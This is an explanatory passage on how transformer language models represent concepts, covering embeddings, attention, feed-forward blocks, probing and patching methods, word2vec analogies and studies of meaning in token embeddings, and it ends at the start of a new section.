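# Where conceptual knowledge is represented in transformer language model embeddings

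## How a transformer turns words into vectors and back

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes a passage of text and computes a probability for every word or piece of a word that could come next. To write, it picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats. Between the passage and the prediction, it works only with vectors, which are lists of numbers. Engineers specify the arithmetic, but the numbers are learned in training, and nobody labels any of them "animal" or "capital city". A trained model still completes sentences about animals and capital cities correctly, so something in those numbers must correspond to such concepts. Researchers disagree about where in the model it is and what form it takes.

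*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can identify across different contexts. Its example is the word "bank", which can mean a financial institution or the side of a river. The word can express different concepts in different sentences, but the concept "financial institution" stays roughly the same wherever it appears. This makes "bank" a convenient word to follow through a transformer.

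### From tokens to scores

A transformer first cuts text into tokens, the units it reads and writes. In the fragment "The steep bank", each word is one token; rarer words usually split into several. The model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens and an embedding matrix with one row of numbers for each. The matrix has 50,257 rows in GPT-2 Small, an old OpenAI model that researchers still use because it is small, and 256,000 in Google's Gemma 2 2B (Liu and Han, 2026, *ICA Lens*). The row for "bank" is its token embedding, and the model looks up the same row whether the sentence is about a riverbank or a financial bank. Older models also add a vector that marks the token's position in the text, while many newer ones encode position later, in the attention step (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Locate, Steer, and Improve*).

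The token embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector that the model keeps at each position in the text. Every layer adds to this vector, and after one or more layers, the vector at the position of "bank" is a contextual embedding, because it now depends on the words before it.

Each layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between positions, using several heads that work in parallel. A head computes a "query" vector from the residual stream at "bank" and a "key" vector at every position up to and including "bank". Multiplying the query with each key gives a match score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one. The head then takes a transformed copy of the vector at each position, multiplies it by that position's weight, and adds the results to the residual stream at "bank". In models that generate text,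 a position receives information only from itself and earlier positions, so at "bank" the model can use "steep" but nothing that comes afterwards.

The feed-forward block works on each position separately. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a memory made of keys and values. Each neuron has a key, a pattern it compares with the residual stream, and a value, a fixed vector. The better the match, the more of its value vector the neuron adds to the stream.

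One layer's update is therefore a sum:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{old}} + \text{attention output} + \text{feed-forward output}$$

In most models, the feed-forward block processes the vector after attention has added to it. In some, such as Microsoft's Phi-2, the two blocks run in parallel. Modern models rescale the vector to a standard size before each block processes it.

After the last layer, the model turns the vector back into words. The unembedding matrix $W_U$ has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and multiplying it with the normalised final vector gives each token a score:

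$$\text{scores} = W_U \cdot \text{norm}(h_{\text{final}})$$

Softmax turns the scores into probabilities. At the position of "bank", these are the probabilities of the word that follows "bank".

### A model small enough to work by hand

Suppose each vector has only two numbers, the first for content related to money and the second for content related to land. (Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and a single number rarely has such a clear meaning.) Let the token embeddings be steep = (0, 2), closed = (2, 0) and bank = (1, 1). The model has one layer, with one attention head and two neurons.

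Suppose that when the attention head processes "bank" in "The steep bank", it puts half its weight on "steep", half on "bank" and none on "The", and copies vectors unchanged. Its output is ½(0, 2) + ½(1, 1) = (0.5, 1.5). Adding this to the vector for "bank", (1, 1), gives (1.5, 2.5).

The first neuron's key and value are both (−1, 1). It computes −1.5 + 2.5 = 1, so it adds its value vector once. The second neuron's key and value are both (1, −1). It computes 1.5 − 2.5 = −1, which the network replaces with zero because it is negative, so the neuron adds nothing. The final vector is (0.5, 3.5).

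Normalisation divides the two numbers by their root mean square, 2.5, which gives (0.2, 1.4). In this example, the unembedding matrix has two rows, eroded = (0, 1) and reopened = (1, 0). "Eroded" therefore scores 1.4 and "reopened" scores 0.2, which softmax turns into probabilities of 77% and 23%. For "The closed bank", the two numbers are swapped, so "reopened" gets 77%.

| Vector at "bank" | after "steep" | after "closed" | cosine similarity |
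|---|---|---|---|
| token embedding | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 1.00 |
| after attention | (1.5, 2.5) | (2.5, 1.5) | 0.88 |
| after feed-forward | (0.5, 3.5) | (3.5, 0.5) | 0.28 |

The last column gives cosine similarity, the usual measure of how alike two vectors are. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, and it is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The two vectors for "bank" start out identical, and the layer makes them different.

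Because every step before normalisation is an addition, we can also divide the result among the parts that produced it. Before normalisation, "eroded" scores 3.5 and "reopened" scores 0.5. The embedding of "bank" contributes nothing to this difference of 3, attention contributes 1 and the neuron contributes 2. Ferrando and colleagues show that the scores of a full-sized model can be divided in the same way, with one contribution from the token embedding and one from each head and feed-forward block.

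By that measure, the neuron contributed most to the lead of "eroded". But it fired only because attention had brought in content from the token embedding of "steep". Deleting the attention output makes the two words tie, while deleting the neuron still leaves "eroded" ahead by 62% to 38%. So even when every number in a model is visible, there is more than one defensible answer to where the river sense of "bank" comes from, and much of the disagreement about real models arises for the same reason.

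### The same word in a real model

Liu and Han ran GPT-2 Small on a short paragraph in which "bank" appears four times. They split each vector into components with independent component analysis, a statistical method that looks for directions along which the vectors are spread least like a bell curve. People then labelled each component by reading the text that scored highest on it.

In the embedding matrix, all four occurrences of "bank" had the same components, with labels such as "Bank, Mortgage", "A Room or Place" and "Letter B". The layers then separated them, and by layer 10 the vector for "bank" in "Maya stopped at the bank" had strong components for departments and investment. The vector for "bank" in "sitting on the grassy bank" had components for crouching or sitting, body movement and open areas.

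The fourth occurrence of "bank" is in the phrase "then a bank of earth holding the river in place", where a human reader takes it to mean a riverbank. The model's vector at that word still had an investment component at layer 10, because the model had processed only the text to the left, which had just mentioned counters, accounts and vaults. A contextual embedding reflects only the context so far, so comparing it with a human reading of the whole sentence can make it look wrong when it isn't.

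### Tools for looking inside

Cosine similarity is a quick first check that needs no training, but it combines everything two vectors share into one score. *Learning Sense-Specific Static Embeddings using Contextualised Word Embeddings as a Proxy* (2021) ranked the nearest neighbours of "bank" by cosine similarity in two sentences, each using a different sense of the word, and "land" was a neighbour in both.

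A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from the model's vectors. Researchers collect vectors with known labels, fit the classifier on some and test it on the rest. In the toy model, "second number minus first" would be a perfect probe for riverbanks, giving 3 after "steep" and −3 after "closed". Real probes can score well by memorising which words carry which label. To check for this, researchers run control tasks, which *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes. They give each word a random label and measure how well the probe learns these labels.

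The logit lens skips the remaining layers and applies the unembedding matrix to an intermediate vector, to see which tokens it already favours. Applied to the toy model after attention, it gives "eroded" 62%. In real models the output is often less helpful. Tuomi (2026), in *Contrastive Projection*, applied it to Phi-2 at the end of "The hot dog was" and "The cold dog was". In the middle layers both prompts gave the same sort of list: "not", "more", "made". Tuomi then subtracted one prompt's vector from the other's, which cancels what they share, and applied the lens to the difference. Now it favoured "delicious" and "flavor" on the hot-dog side and "grooming" on the other. The same subtraction for "The steep bank was" and "The closed bank was", taken at the word "bank", gave "slopes" and "erosion" against "doors" and "branch". (Tuomi chose these cases from several hundred as the most illustrative,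 so they show what the method can do and not how often it works.)

The logit lens also assumes that all layers use the same coordinates as the last one. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* avoids that assumption with the Jacobian lens (J-lens), which interprets a vector by its average effect on the tokens the model may produce now or later.

Unlike with probes and lenses, in an intervention the researcher changes an internal vector or neuron and records how the output changes. The researcher can set a part to zero (ablation) or replace it with the same part from a run on different text (patching). Tuomi patched the hot-dog prompt with vectors from the cold-dog prompt. Without the patch, Phi-2 continued "The hot dog was" with "too spicy for the child". When the vector at "dog" was swapped in layer 2, it continued with "panting heavily". The same swap in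 layer 20 made almost no difference, lowering the probability of a food word only from 0.16 to 0.13. By then attention had already carried the food meaning to "was", where the model makes its prediction.

### What "represented" can mean

People who say that a model represents a concept may be making any of three claims.

The weakest claim is that someone can decode the concept from a vector. Suppose the toy model's vectors had a third number that was 1 for words beginning with "b" and 0 for all others, and that the neurons and the unembedding matrix ignored it. A probe would read this number without error, but changing it could never reverse the order of two words' scores.

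A stronger claim is that the model uses the concept, meaning that changing the concept's representation changes what the model does. The hot-dog case shows that, in a real model, a concept can be readable without being used. In layer 20, Tuomi's lens still gave "flavor" at the position of "dog", although swapping the vector there no longer had an effect. The reverse can also happen. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied transformers that count objects in images and found middle-layer positions where patching flipped the model's answer even though probes recovered little about the count. Barez and colleagues call something a feature only if it predicts the concept and has a causal effect on the associated behaviour.

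The remaining claim is about the model's weights, the fixed numbers that training produced. Before anyone types "Paris", no vector in the residual stream relates to France. When the model processes "Paris is in", its weights produce a vector that raises the score of "France", so the link was already stored in the weights. Ferrando and colleagues illustrate this by patching the feed-forward output from "Paris is in" into a run on "Rome is in", which changes the prediction from "Italy" to "France". The embedding matrix is also made of weights, so this claim covers both what a model looks up for a word and what its neurons add later.

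Much apparent disagreement goes away once each side says which claim it is making. A probe result does not show what information the model uses, and an ablation does not show where training stored a fact.

### Place and form

Where a concept is represented is a separate question from what form the representation takes. The place is a part of the model, such as the embedding matrix, a particular layer, or a neuron. The form is the pattern that stands for the concept, such as a direction in vector space, a curved shape, or the activity of a single neuron. In Tuomi's hot dog example, the food meaning first appears in the output of the feed-forward block in layer 4, at the word "dog". Its form is a direction. The ten neurons that contribute most along that direction supply only about a tenth of the total, and hundreds of others supply the rest.

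Neurons come up under both headings because each neuron's activity passes separately through a nonlinear function, so a single neuron can carry a meaning by itself. The residual stream has no such preferred axes. If all its vectors were rotated and the weights rotated to match, the model would compute the same thing, as Barez and colleagues point out, so there is no reason to expect any single number in it to stand for a concept. Neurons may not be good units even within the feed-forward block. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that networks do not divide naturally into neurons, heads and layers, since single neurons and heads often respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is superposition, in which a network packs more concepts into a space than the space has dimensions. Researchers try to undo this with second networks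 called sparse autoencoders.

Five views of where conceptual knowledge lies have serious support:

1. Token embeddings already store much of what words mean, an idea that goes back to word2vec, a 2013 method for learning one vector per word.
2. The layers build meaning in context, and the fixed vectors are only raw material.
3. Concepts are directions in vector space, and relations such as "capital of" are maps that take one vector to another.
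4. Many concepts are curved shapes, or patterns of similarity among many vectors, which no single direction captures.
5. Conceptual knowledge sits in feed-forward neurons, which recognise a pattern and add what the model has learned about it.

The first, second and fifth are mainly about where knowledge is represented, and the third and fourth are about how, so some of them can be true together. Three questions help test them. Does a model use the concepts that researchers can read out of it? Which representations affect the words it generates? What does preference-based fine-tuning (further training on judgements that one response is better than another) change inside a model, and how far do the effects spread?

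## The case that token embeddings store word meanings

The idea that one fixed vector can hold much of a word's meaning is older than the transformer. It became popular with word2vec, which *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) introduced as a way to learn word vectors from very large amounts of text with little computation. Word2vec produces only a table with one vector per word, the same kind of object as a transformer's embedding matrix. Even if such a table can hold meaning, whether the tables inside language models do is a separate question.

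### Learning from neighbouring words

One version of word2vec, called skip-gram, takes a word and predicts the words around it, up to ten on either side. (The other version does the reverse and predicts a word from its neighbours.) Each word $w$ has a vector $v_w$, each possible neighbour $c$ has a second vector $v_c$, and the probability that $c$ appears near $w$ is

$$p(c \mid w) = \frac{e^{v_c \cdot v_w}}{\sum_{c'} e^{v_{c'} \cdot v_w}}$$

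Training raises the dot product $v_c \cdot v_w$ for pairs that occur in the text. The sum over the whole vocabulary is slow to compute, so a follow-up paper, *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013), used a shortcut called negative sampling. This method raises the dot product for real pairs and lowers it for randomly chosen ones.

"Cat" and "dog" both often appear near "vet", "fur" and "fed", so training pulls their vectors towards the same neighbour vectors and therefore close together. This would happen even if the two words never appeared in the same sentence.

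The underlying idea is what linguists call the distributional hypothesis, that words that occur in similar contexts have similar meanings. It was at first a loose explanation of word2vec. In *word2vec Explained*, Goldberg and Levy (2014) worked through the mathematics, asked why the method produces good word vectors, and answered "We don't really know", calling the distributional explanation "very hand-wavy".

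Later work made it more exact. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) describes the main result. Imagine a table that records, for every pair of words, how much more often they occur together than chance would predict. Word2vec's vectors are a compressed version of this table that keeps only its strongest patterns. Each entry is approximately the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the two words:

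$$\text{PMI}(i,j) = \log \frac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)}$$

Here $P(i,j)$ is the probability of finding the two words near each other, and $P(i)P(j)$ is what that probability would be if they were unrelated.

### King minus man plus woman

The best-known evidence that word vectors hold meaning is that subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen". Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, found this before word2vec existed, in the input vectors of a recurrent neural network, an earlier type of language model. The network predicted the next word, and its input vectors correspond to a transformer's token embeddings.

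A small example shows why the arithmetic can work. Suppose we consider only three neighbours, "who", "throne" and "her", and record how many times more often than chance a word appears near each one. The word's vector is the list of base-2 logarithms of these three ratios.

| Word | near "who" | near "throne" | near "her" | Vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | 4× | 1× | 1× | (2, 0, 0) |
| woman | 4× | 1× | 2× | (2, 0, 1) |
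| king | 4× | 8× | 1× | (2, 3, 0) |
| queen | 4× | 8× | 2× | (2, 3, 1) |

Then king − man + woman = (2, 3, 0) − (2, 0, 0) + (2, 0, 1) = (2, 3, 1), which is exactly the vector for "queen". This works because being royal multiplies the "throne" count by eight for both men and women, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition.

Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, proved a general version, in which analogies hold exactly in vectors built from PMI if each word is a set of yes-or-no attributes and each attribute affects the word's neighbours independently of the others. Their theory also explains the odd earlier finding that analogies survive when researchers delete from the text every pair that illustrates them, such as king–queen and man–woman. The example in the table above likewise works without counting how often "king"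 appears near "queen".

Real counts are less tidy. Suppose "queen" appears near both "throne" and "her" four times as often as chance, so its vector is (2, 2, 2). The arithmetic still gives (2, 3, 1), but the nearest word to that vector is "king", with a cosine similarity of 0.96, compared with 0.93 for "queen".

The usual analogy test excludes the three input words from the possible answers, which hides how often one of them is the nearest word. Mikolov and colleagues mention the exclusion in a parenthesis. On their test of 19,544 questions, skip-gram got 55% of the questions about meaning and 59% of those about grammar. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, removed the exclusion and found that the nearest word was the third input word in 93% of cases and the second in another 5%. In "man is to woman as king is to queen", these are "king" and "woman".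 Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, found that removing the exclusion lowered accuracy from 74% to 21% for a set of word2vec vectors trained on Google News. They also noticed that the standard code could not have answered "doctor" in a well-known example of bias, "man is to doctor as woman is to nurse", because "doctor" was an input word.

The offset between "man" and "woman" still carries information. Linzen compared the full method with a baseline that ignores both words and returns the nearest neighbour of "king". In one set of vectors, the full method got 60% of questions right and the baseline 24%. For plurals, though, the baseline reached 70%, because the word nearest to a singular noun is often its plural. Similarity between words therefore accounted for much of the apparent success of vector arithmetic. This weakens the claim that relations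 are consistent offsets, but it barely affects the claim that word vectors store meaning, which only requires words with related meanings to lie near each other.

Co-occurrence counts can also produce hierarchies of categories. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, started from WordNet, a dictionary that links words by "is a" relations (an owl is a bird, a bird is an animal). They observed that words closer together in WordNet co-occur more often. They proved that, in an idealised tree, this alone makes the main directions of variation among word vectors separate broad categories first and narrower ones later. In one example, an early direction separates plants from animals, and later ones separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. They found this pattern in word2vec and in the unembedding matrix of Google's Gemma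 2B, which Gemma also uses as its embedding matrix.

### A store of meanings in RoBERTa

Word2vec could store meaning only in its word vectors. A transformer also has layers, and these could in principle represent all of the meaning. Its token embeddings would then do little more than identify each token.

Philosophers of language disagree about whether words have standing meanings. On the ordinary view, each word has one, which context then adjusts. Meaning eliminativism, a label from the philosopher Recanati, is the view that standing meanings are unnecessary because speakers can work out what a word contributes on each occasion without storing information specifically about that word. In *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models*, Grindrod and Grindrod (2025) tested the equivalent hypothesis for transformers, that token embeddings are placeholders or hold only information about grammar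 and word form. The hypothesis is worth taking seriously because each token embedding in RoBERTa-base, the model they studied, has only 768 numbers, while the layers together have tens of millions.

RoBERTa is a 2019 model that fills in missing words. Grindrod and Grindrod sorted all 50,265 of its token embeddings into 200 clusters with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each vector to the nearest of 200 centre points, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats. They then went through the clusters by hand and set aside 74, most of which contained only symbols and word fragments. Some of the others grouped words by capital letters, part of speech or endings such as "-ing".

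The 67 clusters listed as the clearest cases of grouping by meaning include one with "smell", "scent" and "aroma" and another with "split", "divided" and "separated". Others contain body parts, family relations or items of clothing. Some reflect facts about the world more than word meanings, such as a cluster of politicians' names and one of North American sports teams. The list is fairly generous, since it includes a cluster with "The", "And", "It", "But" and "That", which share a grammatical role more than a meaning.

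People who look for themes in groups of words usually find some, so the second half of the study used ratings that other researchers had collected from people. The ratings cover valence (how pleasant a word is), concreteness, iconicity (how far a word's form resembles its meaning, as in "fizzle"), taboo, and the age at which people learn the word. For each cluster, Grindrod and Grindrod compared the spread of ratings with the spread across all rated tokens. They also drew 100,000 random sets of the same size, and counted a cluster as sensitive to a property only if its spread was less likely than the spreads of practically all the random sets.

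The effect can be strong. In the cluster with "horrible", "bizarre" and "disgusting", 79% of the 340 tokens with a valence rating score below 4, compared with 18% of all rated tokens. Higher scores are more pleasant.

| Measure | Rated tokens | Sensitive clusters (of 200) |
|---|---|---|
| Concreteness | 12,334 | 60 |
| Age of acquisition | 10,574 | 36 |
| Valence | 8,751 | 27 |
| Iconicity | 8,909 | 9 |
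| Taboo | 1,085 | 6 |

Seventy-three clusters were sensitive to at least one measure. The smaller counts are weak evidence. Two of the six taboo clusters had only one rated token each, and Grindrod and Grindrod suspect that the iconicity result reflects a simpler property, such as the number of syllables. Age of acquisition is not part of a word's meaning, and it correlates with how common the word is. The results for concreteness and valence are harder to explain without meaning, since it is difficult to see how clusters based only on grammar or spelling would separate pleasant words from unpleasant ones.

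The clustering result is good evidence against the placeholder hypothesis, at least for RoBERTa. Grindrod and Grindrod go further and conclude that language models require a lexical store. Clustering cannot establish this, because it shows only that the vectors contain information about word meaning, not that the layers use it or would fail without it. Testing whether they would fail requires removing that information from the embeddings, as experiments with frozen embeddings do.

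### Twenty-eight scales and their side effects

Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, did test whether the layers use the information in the token embeddings, and they worked with newer models, mainly Google's Gemma 3 in sizes from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters.

They began with pairs of opposites. To find a direction for a scale such as kind–cruel, they took ten pairs of antonyms with roughly that contrast, subtracted one vector from the other in each pair, scaled each difference to length one, and averaged:

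$$d_f = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \frac{\text{ant}_j^+ - \text{ant}_j^-}{\lVert \text{ant}_j^+ - \text{ant}_j^- \rVert}$$

Here $f$ is the scale, $N$ is the number of pairs, and $\text{ant}_j^+$ and $\text{ant}_j^-$ are the token embeddings of the two words in pair $j$. A word's score on the scale is the cosine similarity between its token embedding and $d_f$.

In a survey used for comparison, 1,750 people in the United States rated words on such scales, with about 24 ratings for each word on each scale. Dropping unsuitable scales and words left 301 words on 28 scales. The correlation between the embedding scores and the human ratings ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the scale. The two measures therefore share about a tenth to a half of their variation (the correlation squared). That is a lot for vectors that were not trained to match human ratings, but it leaves much of the variation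 unexplained. Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with up to 72 billion parameters gave similar but somewhat weaker results.

The scales also correlate with one another in the models much as they do in people. Psychologists have known since the 1950s that people who rate words on dozens of scales are mostly using three: good or bad, strong or weak, and active or passive. Kozlowski and colleagues looked for the same pattern with principal components analysis, which finds the few directions that account for most of the variation in a set of data. Three components accounted for between 40% and 55% of the variance in the embedding scores, compared with about 11% if the 28 scales had been unrelated. In the Gemma models, the first component was clearly good–bad and the third was roughly active–passive. The second ran from "plain" and "slow" to "spicy" and "fiery", so it did not match strength very well,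 and the researchers describe it as vibrancy.

Overlapping directions should be hard to change one at a time. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.3, moving a word's embedding by 0.35 along one also moves it by 0.35 × 0.3 = 0.105 along the other. The embedding would not move along a direction at right angles to the first.

Kozlowski and colleagues checked whether this affects what a model writes. They asked each model whether it associated a given word more with one antonym or the other, and recorded the probability of each answer. Then they moved the word's token embedding along one of the 28 directions by 35% of its length, rescaled it to its original length, and asked again about the other scales. In their illustration, moving "winter" towards "beautiful" makes the model more likely to call it kind. Across all pairs of scales, these side effects on the other scale were larger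 when the two directions had higher cosine similarity. In the 1-billion-parameter model, they averaged about 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned pairs. The side effects were smaller in the larger models but followed the same pattern.

When Kozlowski and colleagues tried to remove the overlap with whitening, a transformation that removes correlations between directions, the match with human ratings became about 20% worse. At least some of the overlap therefore seems to be part of what the words mean.

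The intervention supports a stronger claim than the clusters do. Changing only the fixed vector changed the model's answers in a way that the geometry of the embedding matrix predicted, so the layers must use some of what is stored there. But the prompt asked directly about a word's associations and gave almost no other context, which is the setting where a fixed vector should matter most. The result does not show how much the vector contributes when a sentence provides more context.

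### Categories, numbers and spelling

The embedding matrix also contains more specific knowledge. Khatir, Kabra and Reddy (2024), in *Aligned at the Start*, linked each token in ALBERT, T5 and Llama 3 to its nearest neighbours and looked for groups with unusually dense links. They found groups for animals, colours, currencies and car brands, and groups of personal names and places that split further by country. When they checked ALBERT's name and place groups against outside databases, on average about 80% of a group's members belonged in it. Numbers also formed groups and were largely in order. Of the years from 1816 to 2021, 96% were among the three nearest neighbours of both the year before and the year after.

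Different models' embeddings also group tokens in fairly similar ways. Llama 3 70B and the largest T5 share 64% of each token's three nearest neighbours, where chance would give almost none. The overlap falls to 47% for the fifty nearest neighbours. Some of this overlap probably reflects spelling and grammar, since the tightest groups in the study tended to follow word forms.

Khatir and colleagues also edited the vectors, replacing the separate groups of Indian and Pakistani names with random draws from a single distribution. They reported fairness scores of 0.72 to 0.76 after the edit, against 0.24 to 0.28 for the original models. In all four models, the original and edited scores add up to exactly 1, which suggests that they are shares of a head-to-head comparison, so it is hard to tell how large the improvement was.

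More surprisingly, token embeddings contain information about spelling. A model receives "peace" as a single token, not as letters, so it has to learn the spelling during training. In *Linear encoding of character-level information in GPT-J token embeddings*, MW and JB trained one linear probe for each letter of the alphabet to recognise tokens that begin with it. Each probe defines a direction, and choosing the letter whose direction is closest to a token's embedding gives the right first letter 98.7% of the time. GPT-J itself gave the right letter 96.7% of the time when prompted for it.

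They then tried to remove the first letter without damaging the meaning. If $e$ is the token embedding and $p$ is the direction for its first letter, the changed vector is

$$e' = e - k\,\frac{e \cdot p}{\lVert p \rVert^2}\,p$$

With $k = 1$, this removes everything along $p$. GPT-J still named the correct first letter for 94.5% of tokens, so the model does not rely on that direction alone. Larger values of $k$ push the vector to the opposite side. For "hatred", GPT-J changed its answer from H to A at $k = 2$, but at $k = 10$ it still defined the word as "a strong feeling of dislike or hostility toward someone or something". The definition became unrecognisable only at $k = 40$. Adding another letter's direction also changed the answer. GPT-J gave the new letter as the first one in 94% of 300 trials, mostly with a recognisable definition, although a larger push often destroyed the meaning.

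It is less clear how much spelling the vectors hold beyond the first letter. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025) reports that linear probes could not extract characters from token embeddings. *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?* (2026) points out that earlier probes testing whether a token contains a given letter anywhere could do well by detecting length, because long tokens contain more letters. That objection does not apply in the same way to first letters. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) summarizes the evidence as showing that token embeddings hold much of a token's spelling, and more of it in larger models, but that letters after the first are only partly there and later layers reconstruct the rest.

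A token embedding works a bit like a dictionary entry, storing a rough meaning, a category, some associations and part of the spelling in the same few hundred or few thousand numbers. It still affects the vectors in later layers. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) tested texts that share words but differ in meaning, and found that their vectors were too similar at every depth of the models, although the original tokens were hardest to recover in the middle layers.

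### One vector for every sense

A dictionary entry can list several senses separately, but a token embedding is a single vector. The vector for "bank", for example, can contain something of each sense, but it cannot indicate which one a writer means. Similarly, "read" has one vector for both the present and the past tense.

Tokens also fail to match words in other ways. RoBERTa has separate tokens, with separate vectors, for "dog", "Dog" and "DOG", and for "dog" with and without a space in front. Words that split into several tokens have no vector of their own. Kozlowski and colleagues had to drop 59 of their 360 words for this reason, although survey respondents could easily rate them.

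These limits also affect the evidence. The antonym scales use only single-token words, the word2vec analogy test leaves out names such as "New York", and Nava and Wyart also excluded candidate words with more than one sense. These exclusions were sensible because the tests need one vector and one meaning per word, but they mean that the best results for stored meanings come from the words that best fit the idea. When the tokenizer splits a word, the model must assemble the meaning from the pieces.

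## The case that meaning is built by the layers, in context

Llama 2's tokenizer splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which means anything like north or east. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) gives several such examples, including "patrolling", which splits into "pat" and "rolling", and "Hawaii", which is two tokens with a capital letter but four without one. Nobody could work out the meaning of the phrase "break a leg" from "break" and "leg" either. If a model represents what such words and phrases mean, its layers must build those meanings.

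The layers must also separate the senses of a word like "bank", which all share one row in the embedding matrix, and keep track of word order. Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) point out in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* that "the dog bit the child" and "the child bit the dog" have identical token embeddings. A model can tell who bit whom only by combining information from several positions, which it does through attention.

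Translations are weaker evidence that the layers build meaning. "Flower", "fleur" and "花" are different strings with different vectors, so the concept they share can't be a single row of the embedding matrix. But their rows could be close together, as the rows for "smell" and "scent" are in RoBERTa, and then the matrix would already contain much of the shared meaning.

So the layers must contribute something, but it is less obvious how much, or whether the fixed vectors need to contain any meaning.

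### How far context moves a vector

Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, made an early attempt to measure the effect of context. The study compared vectors for the same word in different sentences, using GPT-2, BERT (a transformer that processes context on both sides of a word) and ELMo (an older recurrent network). One of its measures, maximum explainable variance, estimates how well a single fixed vector could replace all of a word's vectors in a given layer. It finds the direction that accounts for as much of their squared length as possible, and computes that direction's share of the total:

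$$\text{MEV} = \frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}$$

Here $\sigma_i^2$ is the squared length along the $i$-th of a set of perpendicular directions, ordered from largest to smallest. For the two "bank" vectors in the first section's toy model, the measure falls from 1.00 for the token embedding to 0.94 after attention and 0.64 after the feed-forward block.

Measurements on real models need a correction because all their contextual vectors point in similar directions. In GPT-2, two randomly chosen words have an average cosine similarity of about 0.6 in the middle layers and almost 1 in the last layer. A single direction therefore accounts for a large share of any random collection of vectors. Ethayarajh subtracted this share from the share measured for each word's vectors, and the remainder averaged below 5% in all three models.

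This does not mean that context supplies 95% of a word's vector. The subtraction caps the score at 1 minus the random share, so in GPT-2's last layer it must be close to zero for every word. Ethayarajh also built a fixed vector for each word from its best single direction, and on many tests of word meaning these vectors did better than GloVe and FastText, two standard sets of static word vectors. Contextual vectors evidently keep a good deal of context-free meaning.

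Another result is harder for the static view to explain. The words whose vectors varied most included "the", "of" and "to", which hardly have multiple senses. If the layers only selected one sense from a short list, these words should have varied least. (It also follows that a change in a word's vector need not be a change in the word's meaning. GPT-2 uses the vector at "the" to predict the next word, and almost any noun can come next.)

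### Token vectors made from pictures

A more direct test is to train a model whose token embeddings contain no meaning. Bochkov (2025) did this in *Emergent Semantics Beyond Token Embeddings* by building the embeddings from pictures of the tokens. Bochkov drew each token in a standard font, resized the image to 32 by 32 black or white pixels, converted these 1,024 pixels into 1,024 coordinates with principal components analysis, and scaled the result to length one. The vectors stayed fixed throughout training. "Cat" and "car" start out with similar vectors because they look alike, while "cat" and "kitten" do not.

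Bochkov trained models of 0.2 to 0.5 billion parameters whose embeddings were frozen pictures of characters, and compared them with models that had ordinary trainable embeddings. The training data was about 9 billion tokens of English, mixed in some cases with Russian or Chinese. For the 0.5-billion-parameter models trained on English and Russian, the frozen and trainable versions had nearly identical loss curves, which track how badly a model predicts the next token. A smaller model with frozen pictures of random noise also learned, but five to ten times more slowly. The pictures of real characters carried no information about meaning, so they seem to have helped by carrying information about spelling and length.

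Bochkov puts more weight on a different result, from the multiple-choice exam MMLU, where the frozen model scored 22.29% and its trainable counterpart 11.37%. He attributes the gap to "representational interference", the idea that trainable embeddings have to learn both a token's form and its meaning, and that these two tasks interfere with each other.

But MMLU questions have four options, so guessing gets 25%, and both models scored below that. Neither score is evidence of any reasoning, so the difference between them can't show that one model reasons better. A score of 11% probably means that the model often failed to give a valid answer.

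The tokenizer also had a large effect. Two frozen models of the same size, both trained on English and Russian, scored 27.1% and 8.0% in astronomy with different tokenizers. Some frozen models exceeded 25% in individual subjects, but Bochkov's breakdown covers only subjects with scores above 27%, and selecting subjects that way would include some scores that were high by chance.

The loss curves are much better evidence. They show that a small transformer can learn to predict text about as well without learned meaning in its token embeddings as with it. This contradicts Grindrod and Grindrod's conclusion that language models require a lexical store, at least if the store has to be the embedding matrix. It is unknown whether this result holds for a model with many billions of parameters, and Bochkov names this as the next thing to test.

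The experiment cannot show that ordinary models do without meaning in their token embeddings. When training is free to change these vectors, it does put meaning there. Bochkov's own plot of the embeddings of Mistral Nemo, an ordinary model, shows numbers, professions and animals in loose groups. As the previous section described, Kozlowski and colleagues changed a model's answers by moving such vectors, so a model can use this meaning even if it could have learned to do without it.

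The frozen models could still have a word store. Each picture identifies its token, so the first feed-forward block could learn to recognise the picture and add a fixed vector of meaning, which would recreate the embedding matrix one step later. The loss curves would look the same whether the layers did this or built meaning from context.

### Who did what to whom

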